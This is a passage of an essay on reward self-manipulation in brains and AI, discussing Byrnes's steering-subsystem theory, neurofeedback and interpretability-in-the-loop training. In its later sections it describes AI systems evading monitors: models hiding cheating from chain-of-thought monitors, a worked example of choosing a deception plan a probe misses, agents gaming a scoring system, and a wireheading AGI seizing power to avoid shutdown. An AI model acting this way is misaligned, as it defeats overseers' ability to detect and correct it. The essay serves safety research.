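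This counts as manipulation under the working definition, because the body gets a signal of fullness without a matching meal. People take the drug to be healthier or to look different, not for pleasure, and some users enjoy food less. Their goals override their hunger. As with the hunger striker, Byrnes would trace both sides of the conflict to innate drives, some of which lead people to use their cortex and the pharmaceutical industry's products against another.

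Whether this is a failure of the steering subsystem depends on what one thinks hunger is for. Hunger evolved in animals that often ran short of food, and it now leads to illness in many people, so reducing it may serve its evolved purpose better than obeying it would. An AGI designer has less reason to be pleased, because an AGI with several drives might likewise decide that one was interfering with the others and switch it off, and that drive could be the one that made it care about people.

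### Mice that raised their own dopamine

The cases so far all needed equipment or drugs. Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, asked whether mice could raise their dopamine without either. They implanted the part of the cortex that deals with touch with cells whose glow changes when dopamine is present. In untrained mice, dopamine there rose by itself about once every 140 seconds.

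Foo and colleagues then gave nine mice a drop of sugar water whenever their dopamine passed a threshold, and raised the threshold after each success. The mice had no sound or light to track their progress by. Nothing changed on the first day of training. On the second, the background level of dopamine climbed during the hour-long session, and the bursts became larger and more frequent. The bursts also lasted about 43 seconds, compared with 12 in untrained mice. The effect disappeared the next day, when the sugar stopped, and returned in three mice when the sugar resumed.

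The trained mice seem to have learned something, but it is unclear whether they learned to sense and control dopamine or just to get excited about sugar. Sugar itself raises dopamine, so a lucky burst could bring sugar that causes another burst, without the mouse learning anything. But the same loop was present on the first day and didn't produce this result. Also, the bursts in untrained mice tended to begin 11 seconds after a lick, while by the second day of training they began 5 seconds before one. Three other mice that got sugar at random times showed no rise, though three is a very small control group.

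These mice weren't wireheading. They raised their dopamine to get sugar and stopped when this no longer worked. If the dopamine had been a reward in itself, at least some of them should have carried on. This dopamine may not have been rewarding because the neurons that supply it to the touch cortex don't send branches to the striatum, where Byrnes thinks most learning from reward happens.

Dopamine in the striatum seems to reward mice for what they do when left alone. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* reports that dopamine rose and fell as mice explored an open space with no reward on offer. Movements that came with more dopamine became more common over the next few minutes, and the mice strung their movements together as if to maximise it. According to the review *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, these signals were about as large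 as those for a surprise reward. When the researchers used light to add dopamine after a movement they had selected, mice kept making that movement more often even after the light stopped.

The simpler reading of this is that the steering subsystem rewards exploring, as Byrnes would expect of an innate drive for curiosity, though it could also look like a constant, low-level search for unearned reward. Exploring is useful to a mouse, so on the simpler reading the signal would still be tracking what it evolved to track. But if anything a mouse does can bring a little dopamine, and the mouse repeats whatever brings more, it would presumably also repeat a useless action that raised its dopamine, if it ever came across one.

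### People with a view of their own midbrain

In neurofeedback, a person in a brain scanner can watch the activity of a chosen region on a screen and try to change it. MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, asked people to try to activate the VTA by motivating themselves. Without training, their strategies didn't consistently work. After training with a display of their VTA activity, they could raise it even without the display. Other groups were instead shown activity from a different region, a fake signal or a visual distraction.

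In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, a colleague of the researchers describes taking part in the training. Imagining that she had won a million dollars barely moved the bar on the screen, but imagining herself running past a cheering crowd raised it sharply. Different thoughts worked for different people, and some people in the comparison groups also raised their VTA activity. MacInnes told her that this activity might not come with any clear feeling. If so, most people can't tell when a thought raises it. Duke Today (2016) reported that the team hadn't yet tested whether the training changed behaviour.

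Other studies have found weaker effects. In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, 15 people saw their true midbrain activity and 17 saw it inverted, so the display fell as activity rose. Both groups could already raise their activity before any feedback, which conflicts with what MacInnes and colleagues found. True feedback improved this ability during training.

Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, combined the data of 59 people from two earlier studies, apparently including that one. They measured how much each person's ability to raise midbrain activity without feedback changed after training. The average change was close to zero in every group, at 0.01 and −0.02 for the two groups with true feedback and −0.05 for the group with inverted feedback,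 but people varied widely. In the true-feedback groups, those who improved most during training also tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.62), a pattern not found with inverted feedback. Some people may have learned to raise their midbrain activity, even though the average person apparently didn't.

The largest of these studies, *Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans* (Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues, 2024), recruited 85 people. Over three or four training sessions, 34 of them saw the activity of their VTA and nucleus accumbens, and another 34 saw the activity of unrelated networks. The other 17 received no training. VTA activity rose over the sessions in the trained groups, but not significantly more in people who were watching it. A likely reason is that trying to earn a high score and a smiling face is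 itself rewarding, whatever the score measures. Accumbens activity rose somewhat more in people who were watching it, but the difference fell just short of significance.

People with high VTA activity more often said they had been looking forward to something. This fits the earlier account of the novelist who enjoys imagining his success, since in both cases a pleasant expectation raises the signal before anything pleasant happens. People whose VTA activity increased more also responded more strongly to a hepatitis B vaccine, but Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026) notes that antibody levels didn't differ significantly between the groups. It therefore isn't clear that the training gave anyone control over their immune system, and it's doubtful whether it gave them control over their VTA.

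A pilot study described in *Co-Boost* suggests that people who want a reward more can be worse at producing it for themselves. Regular cocaine users could learn to raise their midbrain activity with feedback by imagining pleasant things other than drugs, but those who craved cocaine more, or had taken more of it, were worse at it. After a single session, the skill did not carry over to attempts without feedback.

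### Joy without a cause

Experienced meditators describe much larger effects. Jhana is a Buddhist practice in which people concentrate to reach eight successive states, the first three of which involve intense joy or contentment. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) scanned a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice. He compared the first state to continuous orgasms and the second to unwrapping a birthday present and finding exactly what he had hoped for.

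The scanner couldn't record the first state because his head moved too much. Over the next four states combined, the signal from the nucleus accumbens was 0.88% higher than at rest, and the signal from the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that tracks pleasure, was 1.44% higher. Areas for sight, hearing, language and movement became less active. Hagerty and colleagues take this as evidence that he wasn't rocking himself or recalling a happy sight or sound. They conclude that he was stimulating his own reward system by purely mental means.

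Activity in the accumbens changed only moderately, despite the ecstasy he described. The researchers suggest that a small reward signal feels enormous when the rest of the cortex is quiet. The accumbens was most active in the second state. By the third, its activity had fallen almost to the resting level, although he reported great contentment, and by the fifth it was below that level, which may reflect short-term tolerance. But meditators say that jhana gets easier with practice, and they don't report withdrawal symptoms.

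This evidence comes from one man, who went through the states once in the scanner, in a fixed order. The scans measured blood flow, so they can't show that he released dopamine. Hagerty and colleagues didn't compare jhana with an ordinary happy memory, which might have raised the signal as much. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, have since used a much stronger scanner to study jhana in a group of people. They analysed how activity is organised across the brain and didn't directly repeat the test of the accumbens.

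There is better evidence that ideas can activate this region. Ferguson, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward, salience, and attentional networks are activated by religious experience*, scanned 19 devout Mormons, who reported a feeling central to their worship. In each of four tasks, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose one to three seconds before the feeling peaked. No innate detector can recognise scripture, so something learned must have triggered the response. But a religious community can bring friends, help and a purpose in life, so it's hard to call this reward unearned.

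### What keeps self-made reward rare

For hunger and salt, the state of the body acts as a check, because the learner can't satisfy the need by imagining food. This check works only up to the point where the separate drives combine into a single signal, so it doesn't limit an electrode that acts beyond that point. The laser in Rossi's experiment also acted beyond it, and being full no longer made any difference.

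Habituation probably limits daydreams too. Once a person fully expects a pleasant thought to feel good, the thought no longer produces a positive prediction error, and the dopamine response should fade. The drop in the meditator's accumbens may be a weak example. Ilango's mice pressed at a steady rate, which suggests that habituation happens before the signal reaches the dopamine neurons, not in the effects of dopamine itself. Habituation wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from wanting the reward, since an old habit may still feel worth keeping even when it brings no surprises.

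Lack of access has the most direct human evidence. When researchers showed people their own midbrain activity on a screen and asked them to raise it, they mostly gained little lasting control. Byrnes expects something like this, because he argues that the part of the brain that proposes thoughts keeps searching for ones that the Thought Assessors will score highly, including ones they score too highly. He calls the relationship adversarial, which fits awkwardly with his advice not to treat the two subsystems as agents. He thinks this pressure would have led evolution to keep the Thought Assessors' settings out of voluntary control. For example, he once cried when a boss shouted at him, although he badly wanted not to. But he thinks people do have indirect control, and with enough skill and planning can probably teach themselves to like something they hate.

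It is harder to say whether people simply don't search enough. Buddhists wrote down the steps of jhana more than 2,000 years ago, but few people have ever mastered them, perhaps because thousands of hours of sitting still don't seem worthwhile to someone who has never felt the result. That reluctance would follow from Byrnes's argument. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that natural selection may also have removed animals that were good at stimulating their own reward systems. If so, humans may be bad at finding such tricks because their ancestors were, not because the tricks are hard to find. No experiment has distinguished between these possibilities.

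An AGI that could read and edit its own code would lose most of these limits. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code, and an AGI with permission to change that code could write its own reward function. Sensors that report on the outside world wouldn't prevent this, just as a full stomach didn't protect Rossi's mice, because the AGI could change the reward value after the sensors had reported. Software needn't get used to a reward unless someone programs it to. The AGI could also look up its reward directly, which no human can do even with a scanner, and test changes on copies of itself much faster than a monk can test changes through meditation.

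One of Byrnes's readers suggested keeping the reward out of the inputs to the AGI's world model, so that the AGI would have no concept of reward to desire. The reader admitted that this would stop working once the AGI looked at its own variables.

The gap between knowing about a reward and wanting it wouldn't automatically disappear. An AGI that had never raised its own reward might read its code, see exactly how to do it, and feel as little temptation as Byrnes does when he thinks about cocaine. But one accidental success could change that, as it did for the man with the button, and a learner that tries many things is likely to have one.

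Byrnes warns that such an AGI could be dangerous. Before it started wireheading, it would be able to think clearly, and it would probably foresee that people would shut it down and repair it. Taking control of the power supply first and then wireheading for as long as it liked would therefore seem much better to it than wireheading for an hour. Rats that pressed until they collapsed couldn't think of such a plan, and people with drug addictions rarely have the means to carry one out.

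## Compassion for a friend who is out of sight

A woman learns that an old friend on another continent is seriously ill. She feels bad at once, although she can't see or hear her friend and nothing has happened to her own body. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes attributes this feeling to an innate drive that responds to what she believes about her friend. He calls the resulting signal Sympathy Reward, which is positive when a friend or someone she admires seems happy, and negative when they seem to be suffering.

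If he is right, the steering subsystem is sending negative reward in response to a belief that comes from her own cortex. She could end this by helping her friend, but also by refusing to believe the news or thinking about something else.

Byrnes uses spiders to explain why evolution would make reward depend on beliefs. If only the sight of a spider brought punishment, someone who saw one could shut their eyes and feel better. The thought of an unseen spider would still seem bad for a while, because it resembles the sight of one, but no punishment would follow, so the dread would fade as the hope of delicious soup did. The thought stays unpleasant only if the steering subsystem keeps punishing it, as it does when it defers to a Thought Assessor.

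Byrnes uses similar reasoning against Beren Millidge, whose model of reward was mentioned earlier in connection with the salt-starved rats. Millidge has argued that empathy didn't have to evolve specially, because a brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will respond to a friend's pain in much the same way. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as many people do about tofu and feta. An adult has had decades to learn that a friend's toothache doesn't hurt them, so a response carried over from their own pain should have faded by now. This argument is good but not conclusive, because ordinary rewards could keep the response going. For instance, a friend in pain is worse company and less able to help.

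### A reward that depends on thoughts

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal activity represents. One simple tool is a probe, a small formula that turns this activity into a number, such as an estimated probability that the model is lying. In interpretability-in-the-loop training, a number like this helps set the learner's reward. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) claims that human brains do a version of this whenever a belief about a friend who is out of sight feels bad.

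A reader asked why Byrnes called this "interpretability", when it sounded like any connection between two parts of the brain. Byrnes answered that he meant any system that takes in the learner's activity and produces a number, even a team of people who pause the model, study it for a week and score it from 0 to 10 for scheming. So he is claiming only that the brainstem's rewards depend on the learner's thoughts, not that the brainstem understands them.

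Many AI safety researchers consider this kind of training a terrible idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the usual reason in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which is that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, named it *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He wants developers to train an AI only on its final output and never on how it got there, because they rely on studying how it got there to find out whether it is misbehaving. He was responding to experiments in which OpenAI penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

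If the same thing happened in brains, the woman's cortex would have learned long ago to represent her friends' pain in a form that the steering subsystem couldn't detect. She would know all about the illness but feel nothing. Byrnes thinks the warning is completely right about language models, so he has to explain why most people aren't like this.

### Why the belief survives

He answers that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and trains them in different ways. A person can expect a tax bill, for example, without wanting one. Prediction trains beliefs, which is why someone sitting at a desk can't sincerely believe they are scuba-diving. Reward trains desires, so it can change how the woman feels about her friend's illness, but it doesn't directly change whether she believes her friend is ill.

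As an oversimplified model, Byrnes suggests treating desires as weights on beliefs:

V = w·b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Each b is the strength of one belief, each w is how good or bad that belief has come to seem, and V is how good or bad the whole thought seems.

Let b₁ be the belief that the friend is in pain and b₂ the belief that she is well. After the phone call b = (1, 0). The woman has never had a sick friend before, so w = (0, 0) and V = 0. Suppose the steering subsystem detects b₁ and sends a reward of r = −b₁, which is −1. The reward then changes the weights:

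w ← w + α(r − V)b

With α = 0.5, w₁ drops to −0.5, and to −0.75 the next time she thinks about her friend. Her belief hasn't changed, and w₂ is still 0 because b₂ wasn't active. Then the friend calls to say the operation went well. Prediction error moves b halfway toward the news, to (0.5, 0.5), but doesn't change w. V rises from −0.75 to −0.375, and the woman feels better because she has better evidence.

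The result would be very different if reward could also adjust b. Since r = −b₁, the most direct way to increase the reward is to reduce b₁. Two steps of 0.5 would take it from 1 to 0 without any news from the friend. Learning from prediction errors would work against this, because the woman still needs to anticipate what her friend will say and do. The easiest way to stop the punishment without making her predictions worse would be to move the knowledge into another entry, b₃, that the steering subsystem doesn't check. This is the failure that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz describe. Byrnes says "The loop doesn't close" in his version, meaning that nothing pushes b in that direction.

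One commenter offered the simpler explanation that people's models of each other's feelings are robust because they are useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that usefulness protects the model but not its connection to reward. A woman whose knowledge had moved to b₃ would still have an accurate and useful model of her friend.

His own explanation depends on how well the brain keeps reward from influencing beliefs. Dopamine reaches the cortex, as it did in the mice that raised their dopamine to get sugar. If it carries a reward signal there and changes what the cortex represents, reward and beliefs are less separate than the model assumes.

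### A plan that the detector misses

On 13 February 2026, a week after publishing the post, Byrnes added a correction saying that reward may not be able to create a way around the detector, but it can select one that already exists.

His example is an AI whose reward function includes a probe for deception. Suppose that deceiving a user earns the AI 10 points and setting off the probe loses it 20. Plans A and B both deceive the user, but A always sets off the probe and B never does, so A earns −10 and B earns 10. If both plans start with a learned value of 0 and α = 0.5, their values move to −5 and 5 after the AI tries each plan once, and to −7.5 and 7.5 after it tries each again. The AI will now choose plan B. Reward hasn't changed how the AI represents deception and wasn't the source of plan B, but once the AI has tried plan B, even by accident, reward makes it a habit.

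Byrnes adds that the AI might get there gradually. If a deception sets off the probe with probability p, its average reward is 10 − 20p. A deception that gets caught half the time averages 0, which is better than plan A, and each variation that gets caught less often averages more. An honest plan could stop this progression. If honesty yields a reward of 4, deception does better only when p is below 0.3, so an AI that has settled on honesty would get less reward if it tried a deception that was caught more often than that, and would probably give it up.

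Byrnes still thinks this arrangement is much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model, since reward can't directly build plan B from nothing. That is somewhat reassuring about an AI that has never thought of a way round its probe. But people nearly always have a plan B (the woman can put off ringing her friend), so it is less reassuring about them.

She can even change her belief this way. If she leaves the doctor's letter unopened and reads only her friend's cheerful postcards, each postcard moves b₁ halfway toward 0, from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Prediction error correctly updates her belief on the evidence she reads, but reward has influenced which evidence that is. So reward can still affect a person's beliefs through their actions, even if, as Byrnes says, the loop doesn't close inside the brain.

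### How people avoid sympathy

Sympathy Reward comes from what Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit, which he thinks sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He doesn't write its output as a formula, but his description amounts roughly to

reward = f × a × s

Here s is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 to 1. The innate quantity f runs from 1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy. Physiological arousal, a, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much the other person seems to matter. If f = 1, a = 0.8 and s = −1 for the sick friend, the woman gets a reward of −0.8.

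*Social drives 1* describes five ways for this signal to fail, and Byrnes thinks people have a motive to bring about each one. The simplest is to think about something else. A person can also attend to someone without seeing them as a person, for example by concentrating on their deformities instead of their face, or by thinking of them as an automaton. In both cases, the circuit produces no output. Coming to see the sufferer as an enemy makes f negative, so their suffering starts to feel good. Deciding that the sufferer is unimportant might reduce a to 0.1 and the reward to −0.1. Convincing oneself that the sufferer is really doing fine changes s.

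Byrnes believes that all of these happen in practice and that they help explain dehumanization, including indifference to the suffering of slaves. They fit the working definition of manipulation well, because the unpleasant signal stops while the suffering continues. Nobody has to plan this, just as the novelist doesn't have to plan to leave his manuscript in a drawer.

Experimental evidence that people avoid empathy only partly fits Byrnes's explanation. In 2019 Daryl Cameron and colleagues repeatedly let people choose between describing a person in a photograph and trying to feel what that person felt. On average, people chose empathy only about 35% of the time. They also tended to avoid it when the faces were happy, even though Sympathy Reward should have made it pleasant. Cameron and colleagues concluded that people were mainly avoiding the mental effort. The photographs showed strangers,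 for whom Byrnes would expect a weak signal, so the result may be weak evidence about how people treat their friends.

The signal can also respond to things that don't need sympathy, such as teddy bears. Byrnes's real-life example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. Even an accurate signal rewards the wrong thing if more matters than how someone feels. Byrnes says that, on its own, the signal would push people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink.

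Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, when looking away is so easy. Part of his answer is that anxiety keeps pulling attention back to whatever is wrong. He also mentions love and a separate drive to think about other people. The rest is that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion. So if he is right, sympathy works as well as it does largely because other drives discourage people from looking away.

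### Approval, real and imagined

The wish for admiration comes from what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2* (2025). He thinks the same circuit produces it when the other person is thinking about oneself. It feels good when friends and idols seem pleased with what one is doing and bad when they seem displeased. Byrnes traces a great deal of behaviour to it, including helpfulness, following norms and the pursuit of prestige. (When f is negative, the circuit instead produces pleasure in an enemy's suffering or a desire to provoke them.)

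People can get Approval Reward just by imagining that someone approves of them. A teenager in baggy jeans, for example, can get a little of it by imagining what his friends would think if they saw him. Byrnes calls this an addiction that nearly all humans share, and says he wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day. He noticed it in himself when he wondered why he always reread his own blog posts after someone important had praised them, and concluded that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

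The number is a guess, and nobody has measured anything like it. But if Byrnes is even roughly right, self-made reward is far more common than the neurofeedback studies suggest, and people don't notice because each dose is so small. Whether this counts as manipulation is less clear. Imagined approval keeps people to their friends' standards when they are alone, which is probably good for their reputation in the long run. Byrnes argues that people feel some reluctance to break a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside still feels nervous. He doesn't expect that reluctance to always stop them.

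The clearest failures involve people who can choose their audience. Someone whose friends disapprove of their interests may drift away and find new friends. A powerful person can hire flatterers. Byrnes adds that Approval Reward also works on the people they hire, because approval from someone important feels especially good, so an independent-minded assistant may slowly turn into a flatterer too. The powerful person has changed only the people around them, not their own brain, yet they now get plenty of approval that carries almost no information about whether they are behaving well.

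### Knowing without feeling

Byrnes's best example of beliefs about other people losing their connection to innate reactions is the social behaviour of many intelligent autistic adults. He suggests that some innate reactions, such as the arousal from eye contact, are often overwhelmingly strong in them. From early childhood, they learn to avoid triggering these reactions by looking away and unconsciously controlling their attention. As adults, they may know that someone is angry with them without having the immediate reaction that other people would. They can still become very good at predicting other people, using the same general intelligence they would use to understand a car engine.

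This is Byrnes's own hypothesis, and the research on eye contact gives it mixed support. In 2017 Nouchine Hadjikhani and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at faces, using a marker to keep their gaze on the eyes. Autistic participants had unusually high activity in a pathway beneath the cortex that includes the superior colliculus and the amygdala. Byrnes would expect this, since he thinks the innate detectors are in or near the superior colliculus.

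But in the same year Jennifer Moriuchi and colleagues studied two-year-olds and found that when autistic children's gaze was drawn to a person's eyes, they didn't look away any faster than other children. The researchers concluded that at this age the children were indifferent to eyes rather than avoiding them. This fits poorly with a theory in which the avoidance starts in early childhood and everything else follows from it, although an average could hide a few children with very strong reactions.

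Studies of empathy don't settle the matter either. Kimberley Rogers and colleagues reported in 2007 that adults with Asperger's syndrome, now diagnosed as autism, scored higher than others on a questionnaire about feeling distressed by other people's distress, but about the same on concern for others. The extra distress fits Byrnes's idea that the reactions are overwhelming. But if these adults had learned to prevent them, one might expect them to report less distress. None of these studies looked for the unconscious control of attention that he describes. His account may be true of some autistic people, but there isn't enough evidence to use it as an example of a learner getting around its steering signals.

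### Does the circuit exist?

Another reader of the February post doubted that the brain has any such system for compassion. They could imagine the brain checking its model of physical space and rewarding itself for moving an object, but they didn't think it could do this for something as complicated as caring about another being's mental state.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes how compassion for a friend who is out of sight might arise. The steering subsystem has innate detectors that respond to signs of other members of the species, such as faces and voices. When a detector fires, it raises a flag that in effect marks the current thought as being about another person. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the flag, so the flag also goes up when someone thinks about an absent friend. The flag then briefly turns attention away from the thinker's own bodily feelings.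 Any feeling the cortex represents in that moment probably belongs to the other person.

So when a man sees his friend hit her thumb with a hammer, his cortex briefly represents pain. His steering subsystem receives much the same signals as if he had hurt himself, but because the flag is up, it treats the pain as hers, without needing an innate concept of a mental state. This is an ingenious answer to the reader's objection, but Byrnes calls the social circuits he builds from these parts speculative and "oversimplified at best". His best guess is that the flag is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. He says the neurons that represent friend and enemy are, to his knowledge, "not yet known to science", but he imagines two groups that inhibit each other, like the neurons for hunger and fullness.

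Byrnes points out in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that there is strong evidence that the hypothalamus runs social behaviour in rodents. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to activate neurons in one part of the mouse hypothalamus, and male mice attacked other males, females and even an inflated glove. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but when Zheng Wu and colleagues activated a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area of such males in 2014, the mice groomed the pups instead. This area also seems to be involved in comforting. In 2021 Ye Emily Wu and colleagues found that mice groom a stressed companion, and that this depends on neurons running from the amygdala to the medial preoptic area.

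Each of these animals was in the same cage as the mouse, pup or glove it was responding to. The experiments show that the steering subsystem can produce social behaviour, and the behaviour in the last one comes fairly close to compassion. They don't show that the subsystem can respond to a belief about an animal somewhere else, which is the part of Byrnes's theory that matters most here.

Beliefs alone may not satisfy some social drives. In 2025 Ding Liu and colleagues described two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus of mice, one active when a mouse is alone and the other when it rejoins its companions. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a divider, but couldn't touch them, still sought out company afterwards as if they had been alone. For loneliness, touch seems to provide a signal that the animal can't produce just by thinking, as the body's sodium does for salt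 appetite.

Byrnes's theory would be hard to test by watching how people behave. One reader asked why a soldier might feel compassion for a wounded enemy if the circuit makes an enemy's suffering feel good. Byrnes replied that f can switch from enemy to friend within a second or two, depending on which aspect of the enemy the soldier is thinking about. The reader said that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went, and suggested several experiments. Byrnes admitted that inventing explanations after the fact was a risk, but doubted that the experiments would settle anything. For example, if people with worse stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more, he could say that eye contact causes the fear, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding eye contact.

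He is right about the experiments, but the theory's ability to explain either result is also a weakness, because it means that neither result would support the theory. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says his hypotheses need maps of the brain's wiring and other data "to ground the armchair hypothesizing". Finding the flag would be a good start. He suggests tracing where an innate face detector sends its signals and then studying each of those places.

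### Should developers train on a model's internal activity?

AI developers can feed a probe's output into a model's reward without waiting for this research, and in 2026 they argued about whether anyone should.

The most widely accepted advice concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In January the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended that developers, all else being equal, avoid training this reasoning to "look nice". The Forum is an industry body, so this was advice from AI companies to themselves. It isn't always easy to follow. As the title says, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a company doing it by mistake. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

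There is less agreement about training on a model's internal activity. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) points out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Nobody objects to using the model's behaviour as the stand-in, and experiments can test whether internal activity is any worse. Critics replied that developers need to keep some way of checking a model that they haven't trained it to satisfy. If they train against signs of deception inside the model and the signs disappear, they can't tell whether the deception has stopped or the model now represents it differently.

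A review of the experiments, *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), proposes a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. Under this rule, developers may train on some measures as long as they keep others in reserve that are unlikely to fail in the same way. The last condition is hard to meet because researchers don't yet know which measures tend to fail together.

The review also weakens the contrast that Byrnes draws between brains and language models. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the reward only makes whole responses more or less likely. The training doesn't work backwards through the probe to calculate which changes in the model's activity would fool it. So language models already have part of the protection that Byrnes attributes to brains, but they lack the rest because the reward still adjusts the same weights that hold the model's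 knowledge. This partial protection is evidently not always enough, since the models that learned to hide their cheating in OpenAI's experiments were under only this indirect pressure.

Whether the model has an easy honest option seems to matter a great deal. The company Goodfire used probes to reward a model for making fewer false claims. *Features as Rewards* reports that the model made fewer of them and that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. The review suggests this was because a model can easily state what it knows and admit ignorance about the rest. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a model for producing exactly the harmful text that a probe was meant to detect, as long as the probe missed it. The model had no honest way to score well, and it learned to evade the probe.

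Another short post, whose title begins *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*, relates the danger of such training to how well a model can hide something without damaging its own thinking. By that standard, the woman's belief that her friend is ill is fairly safe, because she needs it to make sense of everything her friend says. Her attention is much less safe, because she can leave the letter unopened for weeks and still think just as clearly.

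## Artificial learners with a weaker or alterable supervisor

The brain's steering subsystem is much less capable than the learner it trains, and the learner can influence it, whether by managing its own thoughts or by taking a drug. Every brain has both conditions, so it is hard to tell which one makes steering difficult. Engineers can build learners that have only one. A model can learn from a weaker model that it cannot influence. A model can also grade its own work, in which case its supervisor is exactly as capable as it is but completely open to its influence.

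### A strong student with a weak teacher

OpenAI researchers tested the first condition by itself in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), using a small, weak language model to stand in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those answers, which included many mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

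Their measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

(result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, its student gets 75%, and the copy with the perfect teacher gets 90%. The student has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not reduce the student's accuracy.

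A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 0, but the students nearly always scored higher. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also trained the student to be confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, though using models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped. The students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which was the task closest to writing a reward function. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on it.

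Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to what the student already knows. A large model has learned a lot from predicting text, so the teacher only has to indicate which task to do, rather than teach the model how to do it. This is close to Byrnes's account of the spider, in which a crude detector only has to point to a concept that the cortex has formed by itself. The results mildly support the idea that a crude signal can be enough to steer a more capable learner.

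The comparison may make the method look better than it is, though. The large models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, so the knowledge was probably easy to bring out. A model with superhuman knowledge could not have learned it that way. Burns and colleagues also suspect that a small model's mistakes are unusually hard to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think, and may learn human mistakes much more easily.

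Too much training also did harm. When the teacher was far weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once, because it had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's error and reaches a similar conclusion, that the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated and the student shouldn't train on its answers for too long. A brain learns from the same brainstem for a lifetime, so one might expect people to learn its mistakes thoroughly, as they seem to have done with sugar.

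In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described giving the whole problem to AI agents, with details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The teacher and the student were small public models, the student about eight times the size of the teacher. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and shared their findings on a forum. They recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

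The agents' best method also worked on two kinds of problem they hadn't practised on, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. The 0.97 is probably slightly too high, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time. So a weak teacher doesn't have to hold a strong student back, but nobody yet has a method that reliably keeps this from happening.

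### When the learner chooses what gets judged

The nine agents also gamed their own score. Some bypassed the weak teacher, and some recovered hidden answers from the scoring system. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified these entries, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

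The student model in the same experiment did nothing like this, although its teacher was far less reliable than the scoring system. The student learned from a fixed list of answers, so it couldn't choose the questions and had nothing to gain from finding one that the teacher would get wrong. The agents could gain from finding faults in the scoring because they chose what to submit and built on whatever scored well.

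In Garrabrant's example of a strong suggester and a weak checker, the danger is that the checker can be right about a typical answer but wrong about the one it scores highest out of many. Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search for high scores, because it trains a model to repeat whatever has scored best.

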